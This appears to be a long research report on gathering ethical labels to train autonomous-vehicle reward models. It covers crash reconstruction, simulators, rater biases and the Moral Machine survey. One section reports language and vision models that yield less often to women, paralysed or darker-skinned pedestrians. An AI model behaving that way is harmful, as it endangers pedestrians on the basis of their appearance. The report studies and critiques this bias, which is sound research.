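A recording shows only what the driver did, so a simulator has to predict the results of the alternatives. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the traffic ahead stops, and the driver swerves into the next lane and knocks down a motorcyclist. Raters have to decide whether it would have been better to brake in lane and hit the stationary car.

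To reconstruct a crash, the analyst needs the position and speed of everyone involved, the grip of the road and when the danger became visible. An instrumented car measures its own motion well, but its cameras and radar record the scene only from the car's position. Hankey and colleagues warn that usually very little is known about what other drivers were doing or how they reacted. With only a police report, the analyst must also infer the speeds.

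Running the recorded swerve through the simulator is a useful way to check the reconstruction. If the simulated car misses the motorcyclist, something in the reconstruction is wrong. A matching collision is some evidence that the reconstruction is right, but different combinations of speed and grip can produce the same collision and still give different results when the car brakes.

**Replace the driver's action.** The simulated car now stays in lane and brakes. If its speed when the brakes take hold is u, its deceleration is a and the distance to the stationary car is d, its impact speed is

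v = √(u² − 2ad)

Suppose a car is travelling at u = 20 m/s and brakes at a = 7 m/s² with d = 25 metres left. After those 25 metres, its speed v is √(u² − 2ad) = √(400 − 350), or about 7.1 m/s (25 km/h). If 2ad is at least u², the car stops in time.

**Other road users should respond to the car's new action.** The simplest method replays everyone else's recorded movements. That works for only a fraction of a second, because the motorcyclist and the driver behind were reacting to a car that swerved. If the car brakes instead, the driver behind may brake too or may run into it, but a replay would keep the following car on its recorded path. The alternative is to control each road user with a behavioural model, which can react but may not react as the real person would have. If the real driver was looking at a phone, a model of an attentive driver would make braking look safer than it would have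 been.

An injury model estimates the probability of harm from the physics of an impact. Such models are usually statistical curves fitted to past crashes. For example, if the probability of a serious injury in the stationary car is 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 0.1v)), where v is now the impact speed in km/h, then the probability at 25 km/h is about 8%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Impact speed | Probability of serious injury |
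|---|---|---|
| Original reconstruction | 25 km/h | 8% |
| Better grip: deceleration of 8 m/s² | No collision | 0% |
| Worse grip: deceleration of 6 m/s² | 36 km/h | 20% |
| Initial speed 5% higher | 34 km/h | 17% |
| Braking begins 0.2 seconds later | 37 km/h | 22% |

None of these changes is large, yet braking goes from harmless to a one-in-five chance of serious injury. The formula subtracts two large numbers that are nearly equal, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. Crashes that a driver could almost have avoided are the most sensitive to such errors, and they are also the ones in which the choice of action matters most.

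The injury curve is another source of uncertainty. Injury risk depends heavily on each vehicle's change in speed, known as delta-V, as well as on the impact speed. If a moving car hits a stationary car of equal mass and they move off together, each car's speed changes by half the impact speed. If the moving car is twice as heavy, its speed changes by a third of the impact speed and the other car's by two-thirds. Two simulations with the same impact speed can therefore distribute the harm quite differently. A curve fitted mostly to belted adults in cars would also be of little use for predicting injuries to a motorcyclist or a child.

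These errors affect the two options unequally because the outcome of the swerve is known, while the outcome of braking is only predicted. Showing raters film of the casualty beside an animation of the braking would invite outcome bias, since the driver could not have known that the motorcyclist would be hit. It would be fairer to simulate both options many times under slightly different conditions and show raters the range of results for each. If their preference changes within that range, the label should say that the answer depends on facts nobody has established. Forcing raters to choose would turn an error in the physics into an apparent moral preference, and the reward model could not distinguish the two.

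Recorded crashes also differ from the situations an automated vehicle would face, and better physics would not fix this. Human drivers' speed, attention and following distance determined which crashes were recorded. An automated vehicle that drives more slowly might never end up in the motorcyclist's scene, and it would face other dangers that human drivers seldom do. Reconstructed crashes are still useful starting points, but developers would also need scenes that result from the vehicle's own driving.

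### TrolleyMod and invented dilemmas

Researchers can also create dilemmas in a simulator without any recording. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2018) presents open-source software for doing this, built on CARLA (Car Learning to Act), a free urban driving simulator. CARLA runs on the Unreal video game engine and provides streets, traffic, pedestrians and simulated sensors. It reports speed, acceleration and collisions, and researchers can connect their own driving software to it.

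TrolleyMod puts the participant in the driver's seat of a car that accelerates by itself. One or more potential victims stand on each side of the road, and the participant can only swerve left or right. The experimenter can add invisible barriers so that the car is certain to hit somebody or something. After each collision, the program records what the car hit and starts the next scene. Its files can specify each pedestrian's age, gender, group and special traits such as pregnancy or disability.

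Behzadan and colleagues wanted more realism than simple online surveys offer, and a record of how people perform in real time. They suggested using the results to train vehicles, and planned to connect the software to inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's goals from their actions. They also hoped to run the software in web browsers and on phones. Their paper describes the software's design but reports no decisions by participants, so it provides no evidence about what people would choose or what a network would learn from those choices.

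The original design has some clear problems as a way to collect the labels Goodall proposed. The automatic acceleration is meant to make participants decide quickly, whereas Goodall wanted to remove time pressure. A hurried swerve is a behaviour label even in a simulator, and it may reflect reflexes more than ethics. Participants also cannot brake, which is what most drivers would try first. The barriers make a collision certain, so the scenes leave out the uncertainty of a real road.

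Most of this depends on how the simulator is configured. The same kind of simulator could freeze a scene at the moment of decision, restore the brake, play several candidate trajectories and let raters take as long as they like. It could also vary one fact at a time, such as whether the motorcyclist was speeding, which recordings almost never allow. But it cannot show that the invented scenes resemble those on the road. A developer could instead start from a recorded near-crash in which a vehicle swerved into an empty lane, add a cyclist to that lane and ask raters about the result. Only the moral conflict would be artificial, because the road, traffic and timing would come from the recording.

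### Whom drivers fail to stop for

Drivers' everyday behaviour is much easier to record than crashes, and it includes small decisions about other people's safety, such as whether to give way to a pedestrian. For *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues filmed two intersections in Austin, Texas, for a total of 54 days in spring and early summer 2024. One was on the University of Texas campus and the other beside a busy frontage road. Trained assistants recorded 20,995 crossings, 3,124 of which involved an interaction with a vehicle.

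The assistants noted each pedestrian's apparent gender, age group and skin tone, and any visible signs of housing insecurity, such as layered, untidy clothing or a shopping cart full of belongings. A driver counted as failing to yield if they did not stop when the law required it, or did not take reasonable care to avoid somebody already in the road. After removing incomplete records, the researchers analysed 2,767 interactions. Drivers failed to yield in 368 of them, or 13.3%.

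They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the probability of an outcome while holding the other recorded characteristics constant. It showed these differences in the probability that a driver would not yield:

| Pedestrian | Compared with | Relative change in failure to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing against the signal or outside the crosswalk | Crossing legally | +150.0% |
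| Visible signs of housing insecurity | No such signs | +112.6% |
| Apparently over 40 | Younger | +84.7% |
| Brown or Black | White | +22.1% |
| Male | Female | +21.9% |
| Crossing in a group | Crossing alone | −21.2% |

These are relative changes. If drivers failed to yield to 12 in every 100 white pedestrians, a 22.1% increase would mean about 15 in every 100 Brown or Black pedestrians in otherwise similar circumstances. The model uses one estimate for Brown and Black pedestrians, so it cannot show a difference between them. The gender gap was much wider at night, when drivers were 82% more likely to fail to yield to a man than to a woman.

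Because there were few failures to yield, Haddad and colleagues kept any effect that passed an 85% confidence threshold rather than the usual 95%. The effects of skin tone and gender would also narrowly pass at 95%, but the effect of crossing in a group would not. The housing result is large and statistically clear, but it is based on few people. The published percentages imply about 58 interactions with pedestrians who showed such signs, and the driver did not yield in about 23 of them.

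The model accounts for illegal crossing, so the higher rate of illegal crossing among men or Black pedestrians does not explain the gaps. They might be explained by differences the researchers did not measure, including walking speed, pedestrians' gestures, the drivers' characteristics and how vehicles sped up and slowed down. The researchers suggest that drivers could lose patience with older people's slower pace. The assistants also judged age and skin tone from a distance. Two intersections in one city, one of them on a campus, cannot represent drivers in general. Haddad and colleagues interpret the racial gap as consistent with implicit bias and earlier field experiments. Their data show that failures to yield were associated with pedestrians' appearance but do not establish what was in the drivers' minds.

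The drivers' motives hardly matter when a network learns by imitation. In *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025), Chandra Bhat, who led the project, predicts that a driverless car trained on the footage would reproduce the pattern and yield less to men, people with darker skin and people who look homeless. This is plausible, but nobody on the project trained a car to test it. The result would depend partly on the network's inputs. A network that receives raw camera images could learn to respond to skin tone or clothing. If it received only each pedestrian's position, size and speed, it could not respond to skin tone directly, although a slow walk or a large cart might still affect its decision.

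It would also depend on what developers used the recordings for. *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World* (Haddad and Bhat, 2025), a related report, presents the labelled interactions as a resource for training roadside systems to detect people and predict what will happen. Such a system could help warn of danger by predicting that a human driver is unlikely to stop for a particular pedestrian, but a vehicle trained to copy that driver would endanger the pedestrian, even though the label was accurate. Developers therefore need to decide before training whether they want a system to predict the labelled behaviour or imitate it.

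### Demographic effects in general-purpose models

Some researchers want vehicles to use large language models, which are trained on text, or vision-language models, which also process images, because these models apply general knowledge to unfamiliar situations. The models' training data reflects human habits, so they could acquire biases without any labeled examples of yielding. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, using a benchmark called FairYield.

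To test the language models, the researchers started with driving images in which a nearby pedestrian was about to cross, and produced 3,157 written scenes with no demographic details. They then made copies that added only a detail such as the pedestrian's gender, religion or disability, and asked the models whether the vehicle should stop. Because the rest of the text stayed the same, any change in the answer must come from the added words.

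Of the four models, Qwen-3, which has 8 billion parameters, changed its answers most with the pedestrian's description. It chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was a woman. When the pedestrian was described as paralysed, it chose to stop in 10%. The other three models nearly always stopped. Llama-3.1's rate fell to 95% for paralysed pedestrians and was at least 99.6% for every other disability description. GPT-4o's differences were as small as half a percentage point, though some were statistically significant. With thousands of scenes, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter much, so the size of each difference is more informative than the number of significant results.

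The researchers tested images differently because they could not find photographs identical except for the pedestrian. They selected images in which a model itself estimated that the pedestrian meant to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. They then asked the model whether the car should stop and, separately, what the pedestrian's characteristics were. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it classed as having fair white skin and for none it classed as having dark skin. Qwen-3-VL chose to stop for 35% of women and 28% of men.

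This second test is weaker, as Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge. The demographic categories are the model's estimates, and the photographs may differ in lighting, distance or traffic. The answers are also inconsistent. The median rate of choosing to stop ranged from 1% to 30%, even though each model had just indicated that stopping was necessary. Models this inconsistent are poorly suited to driving, and it is hard to know what their demographic differences would mean in a working system.

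The results also don't fully support the title's claim of inheritance. The skin-tone pattern in Qwen-2.5-VL resembles the one observed among US drivers, but SPHINX, another vision-language model, chose to stop for 20% of people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white. Qwen-3 was least likely to stop for women, whereas drivers in Austin were less likely to stop for men. The text experiment shows that a demographic description can change some models' answers about yielding, but it doesn't trace those changes to human driving. Neither test put a model in control of a moving vehicle, real or simulated.

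Researchers could test directly whether a driving policy learns the disparity in drivers' yielding by training it on recordings such as those from Austin and running it in a simulator. They would repeat the same crossing, changing only the pedestrian's appearance and keeping position, speed and timing fixed. If the policy yielded less often to some pedestrians, and a second policy trained on recordings without the disparity did not, the recorded drivers' behaviour would be the likely cause.

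Before any training, developers could run a similar check on judgement labels by showing different groups of raters the same simulated scene with different pedestrians, to see whether appearance affects their scores. Raters watching a film of a crash can see the same skin tones and shopping carts as the drivers did, and these may influence them even though they have more time. Replacing every pedestrian with a neutral figure would hide such cues, and Yoldas and colleagues found that models tended to yield more often when they had no demographic information. But neutral figures would also hide facts that can matter to safety, such as a wheelchair or a child's height.

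## Experiments on what changes a rater's judgement

Psychologists have tested parts of Goodall's case for unhurried scoring by giving people similar choices under different conditions. These experiments can measure whether extra time makes the choices more consistent and whether it pushes them in a particular direction. They can't directly measure whether the choices become more correct, because crash ethics has no established correct answers to compare them with.

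### One second or four

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at Osnabrück University in Germany that put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Wearing a headset, participants travelled down a suburban road until two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane. They chose a lane with the arrow keys and had no brake. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and in some trials one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in the slow trials and one second in the fast trials. Each person completed nine trials at each speed, and after the researchers excluded four people, 909 choices remained per speed.

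The researchers then fitted a value-of-life model, which gives each obstacle a single number and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which of two obstacles people will spare. In the slow trials, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64, so the model predicts that people will spare the boy 65.5% of the time. The full model also allows for a preference for the left or right lane and for the lane the car started in.

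Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with a more detailed one and a simpler one. They measured accuracy by repeatedly fitting each model to nine-tenths of the choices and predicting the rest.

| What gets its own number | Parameters | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Every obstacle (value of life) | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
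| Five broad categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pair model can represent circular preferences, such as sparing a goat over a boar, a boar over a deer and a deer over a goat. Its predictions were still slightly worse than the value-of-life model's, which is some evidence that a single scale can describe simple choices like these.

The 91.6% accuracy is less impressive because the category model does almost as well, even though it gives a child and an adult the same value. Much of the accuracy must come from easy choices, such as sparing a person rather than an object. Choices between two people were rare. When a man and a woman appeared together in the slow trials, the model's predicted chance that the participant would hit the man was 42%, but participants hit him in four cases out of five. Three of the four people excluded had also contradicted the model in more than half of their trials.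 Removing them probably made little difference to the accuracy, but a developer who cleaned a crash dataset this way would discard raters for disagreeing.

With only one second to choose, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and the range of values shrank by half. Some of this was due to participants pressing the wrong key. Sütfeld and colleagues assumed this had happened whenever a participant hit an obstacle while the other lane was empty, which occurred in 2.8% of the slow trials with an empty lane and 12.0% of the fast ones. If participants made this mistake equally often when both lanes held an obstacle, a rough calculation suggests that mistakes alone would reduce accuracy from 91.6% to about 83.5%, which is most of the fall to 80.8%. The researchers say they cannot tell whether hurried moral preferences were less clear-cut or whether errors explain the whole effect.

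Fewer slips would improve training data, but a rater who clicks on a frozen image can avoid slips without thinking harder about ethics. Four seconds is also much less time than the unhurried scoring that Goodall described would allow.

### Longer than four seconds

*How does the method change what we measure* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two later studies from the same laboratory. In the first, 43 people wore a headset and had about four seconds per choice, while 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second, 93 people wore headsets and had about four seconds in some trials and 1.2 to 1.6 seconds in others. The shorter limits weakened the preference for sparing younger people, but the researchers found no clear difference between four seconds and unlimited time.

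Longer thought may still have an effect. The estimates were imprecise, and for the preference for young people, the data were compatible with a sizeable change in either direction. Also, between 72% and 82% of the answers given without a time limit came within the time that the headset group had, so most people did not use the extra time to deliberate. A developer who wants considered judgements may therefore need to ask raters for reasons or make them wait.

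In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) gave participants either five or 30 seconds to decide. In their first online study, an automated vehicle had to kill either a pedestrian on a crossing or its own passenger. Participants with five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, and those with 30 seconds did so 36.5% of the time. In a later study, where the vehicle carried two passengers, the gap was much larger among people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. In that group, 4.3% of those with five seconds were willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 60.0% of those with 30 seconds.

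The survey software in these online studies did not enforce the time limits, so the researchers dropped participants in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and those in the unhurried group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 people in the first study. If people who decide quickly have different moral views from people who decide slowly, these exclusions would create a difference between the groups that the time limit did not cause.

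A laboratory study in Denmark avoided this problem because its software accepted only answers given within the time limit. Its 128 participants each judged 28 dilemmas from three viewpoints. Some had up to five seconds per choice, and others had up to 60. The table gives the percentage of choices that sacrificed the pedestrians.

| Imagined viewpoint | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
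| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

Time to decide still affects people's answers here, although less than in the online studies. Frank and colleagues argue that hurried people follow a simple rule against harming pedestrians, while people with more time count lives. Counting lives cannot fully explain the effect, because answers also shifted in the first study, which had one life on each side.

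The table also contains some of the best support for Goodall. The gap between the passenger's and pedestrian's viewpoints is about 23 percentage points when raters had five seconds and 15 points when they had 60 seconds, so extra time seems to have reduced self-protection without removing it.

Whether the slower answers are better depends on one's ethics. Somebody who wants to save the most lives will probably welcome the shift when there are more passengers than pedestrians, but anyone who believes a person on a crossing has a right not to be run over will think the hurried participants were closer to the truth. Research on other dilemmas has not settled the direction of the effect. As Sütfeld and colleagues recount, Suter and Hertwig found in 2011 that people given eight seconds chose to minimise total harm less often than people who had to deliberate for three minutes, at least in cases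 of strong moral conflict. Other experiments found no effect of time pressure.

### At the wheel and afterwards

Goodall also expected drivers to condemn some of their own manoeuvres once the danger had passed. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross reported a small test of this in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices*, presented at a driving-assessment symposium in 2019. Sixteen drivers each spent 10 to 15 minutes in a simulator. At the end, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into their lane, and their brakes stopped working. They could swerve left into the bus, swerve right into barriers or barrels, or stay in lane and hit the truck. Afterwards they watched a video of the situation and named the response they considered most ethical.

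Nine of the 16 drivers steered into the bus, three steered right and four did not steer. So seven spared the bus, but 11 later chose a response that would have spared it. Only half of the drivers had done what they later called most ethical. The totals imply that six hit the bus and later preferred to spare it, while two did the reverse. With so few people, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29).

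The mismatch may also have little to do with ethics. Fourteen of the 16 drivers pressed the brake, so most were trying to stop. None described the event as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues are not sure that the drivers noticed the bus. Four people later named braking as the most ethical response, although the simulator had made it useless. A label based on behaviour would record a manoeuvre that may not have been a decision, as with the inattentive drivers in the 100-Car study.

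Virtual reality can produce a much larger gap between what people judge acceptable and what they do. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley and save five people. Of the participants who judged a written version, 10% said pushing him was acceptable, but 63.3% of those in virtual reality pushed him.

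Judgements about traffic dilemmas seem less sensitive to how the scene is presented. In the 2019 Osnabrück experiments, people spared children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%, with only small differences between realistic scenes and text. In the second study, however, they spared elderly people noticeably more often in the realistic scenes. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" may draw attention to age, or that participants may have mistaken the virtual figures for younger adults. The first explanation would mean that the text exaggerates age and the second that the picture obscures it, so they have opposite implications for a developer.

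Each format also adds errors of its own. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some participants said they had made their choice in the virtual version by mistake or on impulse, while nobody said this on paper. *Goodness behind a wheel* points out that written dilemmas leave out details people would use on the road, and that answers to them can change with the wording. For judgement labels, which do not require the rater to drive, an ordinary screen is probably adequate and much cheaper than a headset.

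### The rater's viewpoint

In the Danish experiment, the same people judged the same 28 dilemmas from all three viewpoints, and their answers shifted in favour of whichever party they imagined being. In the online studies, people who imagined only observing the event answered much like those who imagined being passengers, so telling raters to be neutral does not guarantee that they will be. Frank and colleagues think this similarity may be because most of their participants often travelled by car.

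The effect of a rater's viewpoint varies with the scene. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people virtual crashes from the viewpoint of a passenger, pedestrian or observer, and let them replay each pair of outcomes as often as they wished. This procedure is close to the scoring Goodall had in mind. When the choice was between hitting pedestrians and driving into a parked van, nearly everyone preferred the van. When a cliff replaced the van, passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to put the car's occupants at risk. Viewpoint made no significant difference to choices between children and adults, or between people on the road and people on the pavement.

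Observers were not especially confident, though. Among people who chose to endanger the adults and spare the children, average confidence was 36 out of 100 for observers and 55 to 59 for pedestrians. A label that records only the choice would lose this difference.

In a second study, with 368 people and simplified animations, Kallioinen and colleagues found that people judging from different viewpoints agreed more about self-driving cars than about human drivers. Such agreement would make training easier, but later results are less encouraging. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports strong differences between passengers, pedestrians and observers in four experiments on autonomous vehicles. Participants tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives, although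 this tendency weakened as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants had distorted their answers to look good.

Small details of a picture can affect judgements as much as the viewpoint does. In one study, Frank and colleagues moved the passenger of an automated vehicle from the front seat to the back, which roughly doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian rather than the passenger. The passenger had no control in either seat, and the picture showed no steering wheel. In another study, participants were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light. The researchers had expected the opposite, and realised that participants might have thought the red light was for the car. When they drew separate lights for the Danish experiment, crossing on red made the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian 3.6 times as high. A reward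 model trained on responses to the ambiguous picture could have learned to favour pedestrians who cross on red.

### Knowing how it ended

Raters have time to review a crash, but unlike the driver, they may already know who got hurt, which can bias their judgement. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five experiments in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or monetary gambles and their results. The students then rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so they could learn nothing new about the quality of the decision from the result. They still gave better ratings when things had turned out well.

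The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, who each judged 15 medical cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found outcome bias. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, note that researchers have also found this bias in judgements about ethics. It is therefore likely to affect crash scores too.

Hindsight bias, a separate error, makes an event seem to have been more predictable than it was. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending to have been more likely than did people who didn't know. A rater with outcome bias, by contrast, may accept that an injury was unlikely and still mark the decision down. Showing raters the vehicle's own probability estimates could reduce hindsight bias, but not necessarily outcome bias, since Baron and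 Hershey's students showed outcome bias even though they already had the information they needed.

### Suppose the vehicle swerves

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an automated vehicle is approaching a bend when a cyclist falls in front of it. If it brakes in lane, it has a 40% chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. If it swerves into the opposite lane, it will miss the cyclist but has a 5% chance of injuring an oncoming motorcyclist just as seriously. The vehicle swerves when a motorcyclist is coming around the bend.

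Suppose two raters judge the same swerve, made by a vehicle with the same information in each case. One sees the scene frozen at the moment of decision, with both candidate trajectories and their probabilities. She prefers the swerve and scores it 9 out of 10. The other watches the film to the end, sees the motorcyclist lying in the road and scores the swerve 3 out of 10. His low score may reflect hindsight bias, if he thinks the vehicle should have expected somebody around the bend, or outcome bias, if he accepts that the risk was only 5% but still blames the vehicle.

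Suppose that 100 vehicles make this swerve, 95 of them harm nobody, and raters judge each swerve only by its result. If the training set contains all 100 films, raters will prefer the swerve to braking 95% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score swerving higher. But crash databases underrepresent harmless outcomes. If the database contains the five harmful swerves and only five of the harmless ones, approval falls to 50%, and the model will score swerving and braking equally. If it contains only the harmful swerves, approval falls to zero.

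Outcome bias therefore distorts ratings most when the scenes were chosen because they ended badly. Including near-crashes, as Goodall proposed, would help, but hiding the ending would help more if raters cannot guess it. Raters who know that every scene comes from a crash file will expect an injury even when the video stops early, so developers should mix in scenes that ended harmlessly.

### Acting and not acting

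Omission bias can affect a rater who does not know how the event ended. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron studied it in 1991 using stories, including one about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make him ill. Many participants thought it worse to recommend the dish than to say nothing while the opponent ordered it, even though the intention and the result were the same.

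Crash experiments give mixed evidence on whether people prefer to keep the car on its current course. Participants in the 2017 Osnabrück study tended to stay in their starting lane when they had four seconds to choose. The fitted model implies that they would stay about 62% of the time if the two obstacles had equal value. The tendency disappeared when they had only one second. The 2019 study found a similar reluctance to change lanes in its first experiment but no conclusive effect in its second. Frank and colleagues reversed their dilemma so that the car would hit a barrier unless it swerved into the pedestrian, and participants' answers hardly changed.

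Extra time therefore does not reliably remove omission bias, and the 2017 result suggests it may sometimes let the bias appear. The effect was too small to matter when one lane held a person and the other an object, but it did matter in close cases, which Goodall's written rules would leave to the network.

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) studied judgements closer to crash scoring. In two studies with 1,638 people, they asked what a self-driving car should do when the consequences are uncertain or unknown, and how people judge the car after it has harmed a road user. They describe the result in their subtitle as "a preference for defaults". If raters favour a default such as staying in lane, a reward model trained on their scores will learn to favour it too.

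Developers could test whether raters judge swerving differently from staying in lane by showing them each scene twice, with the vehicle starting in a different lane each time. If raters protect a cyclist only when doing so requires no swerve, the difference between acting and not acting must be influencing them. Averaging the two sets of labels would remove that influence. But anyone who agrees with Keeling that doing harm is morally different from allowing it would object that averaging removes a legitimate reason along with the bias. Someone would still have to decide whether the effect belongs in the training data.

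### Choosing what raters see

No single display suits every purpose. Raters who judge an action should not see its result, but raters who judge how bad an injury is obviously need to know about the injury. These are the main options:

| Purpose of the labels | What to show | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model to score actions | The moment of decision, the candidate trajectories and the vehicle's probability estimates | The ending, and whether the scene came from a crash or a near-crash |
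| Set the severities in Goodall's formula | The injuries and damage | The manoeuvre that caused them |
| Predict how the public will react to a crash | The whole event, including the injury | Technical estimates that the public would not have |
| Model how human drivers react | A simulator in real time, with working brakes | Any warning that a crash is coming |
| Check raters for bias | Two versions of a scene that differ in one fact | Any hint about which fact changed |

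The first row follows ordinary good practice for reviewing decisions. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019), a summary of Baron and Hershey's research, advises reviewers to consider what was known at the time before giving feedback. For crash scoring, developers should also collect labels from several viewpoints and record which one each rater had. Otherwise, a dataset scored mostly by people who imagine themselves in the car could unintentionally favour the car's occupants.

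Viewing conditions change the labels, but the conditions that produce the most consistent labels may not produce the most correct ones. In the 2019 Osnabrück study, Sütfeld and colleagues found that people given about four seconds preferred more strongly to spare the young than people given less than two. Participants also tended to spare women over men, with little disagreement. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rules out choosing between people by age or gender. A reward model trained on the slower answers might therefore predict raters more accurately than one trained on the hurried answers, but also break the German rule more consistently.

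## Surveys of crash choices and the models fitted to them

The experiments on what changes a rater's judgement each had at most about 1,600 participants. Online surveys can reach millions, and researchers have already fitted preference models to the largest of them, the Moral Machine. Its answers are very simple judgement labels, because people see two ways a crash could end and click the one they prefer.

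### How the Moral Machine builds a dilemma

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. By December 2017, about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture.

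Software generated the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Two dilemmas tested each of six characteristics of the victims: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the size of the group. The remaining dilemma was completely random. The software also randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The 20 possible characters included a doctor, an executive, a homeless person and a criminal. Visitors were very unlikely to see the same dilemma twice, because about 26 million were possible.

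This variation lets researchers estimate each factor's effect separately. Visitors were an estimated 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Since one group always lives and the other dies, visitors must have spared the young about 74.5% of the time.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the elderly. Visitors moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally. They also had weaker but clear preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status. They gave the least weight to whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether the car had to swerve.

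An average can hide the conditions under which a preference disappears. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) give the example of staying on course in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, a literature review from the University of Warwick. The Moral Machine's published average shows a slight preference for staying on course. Other studies found some support for staying on course when one pedestrian was in the way, but little when there were ten, and we can't tell from the average whether the Moral Machine's visitors made the same distinction.

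### Regional differences and a self-selected sample

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters of countries whose respondents answered similarly. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

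The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly favoured women and fit people, and cared less than others about sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had similar preferences for law-abiding pedestrians, but respondents from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. A policy trained on the worldwide average would treat jaywalkers the same everywhere, including in countries where people are more tolerant of them.

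The visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women. To check whether this skew affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the US answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. They also examined political and religious views, and none of the six characteristics reversed a preference.

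These checks are reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for other traits that lead people to visit such a website. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what society wants.

### What visitors knew that a car would not

The outcomes in the Moral Machine's dilemmas were known with certainty, as in other standard dilemmas. Awad and colleagues accept that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the project manageable. Visitors also knew things about the victims that no camera image could show, such as whether a pedestrian was a doctor or a criminal, so a model that learned a value for doctors could never use it on the road.

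Even the visitors may have found some characters hard to identify. They saw only pictures unless they clicked for a written description, and those who read the descriptions showed stronger preferences.

Visitors also had no way to say that a characteristic should not count. If a dilemma put one man against one woman, a visitor who valued them equally still had to choose which to save. If that visitor saved the woman, the label was the same as one from somebody who thought women's lives were worth more.

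### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test what happens when people can refuse to discriminate. They asked one question for each characteristic. Some participants had to say which group a self-driving car should kill, and others could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

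The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save the women, but 97.9% took the equal option when it was available.

This difference would greatly affect a reward model. If a developer fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the forced answers, women would score 1.96 points higher than men, but the gap would be at most 0.04 if the developer counted each "treat equally" answer as half a vote for each side.

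Participants might have liked the third option only because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it for another 843 people to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the main exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considered personal features.

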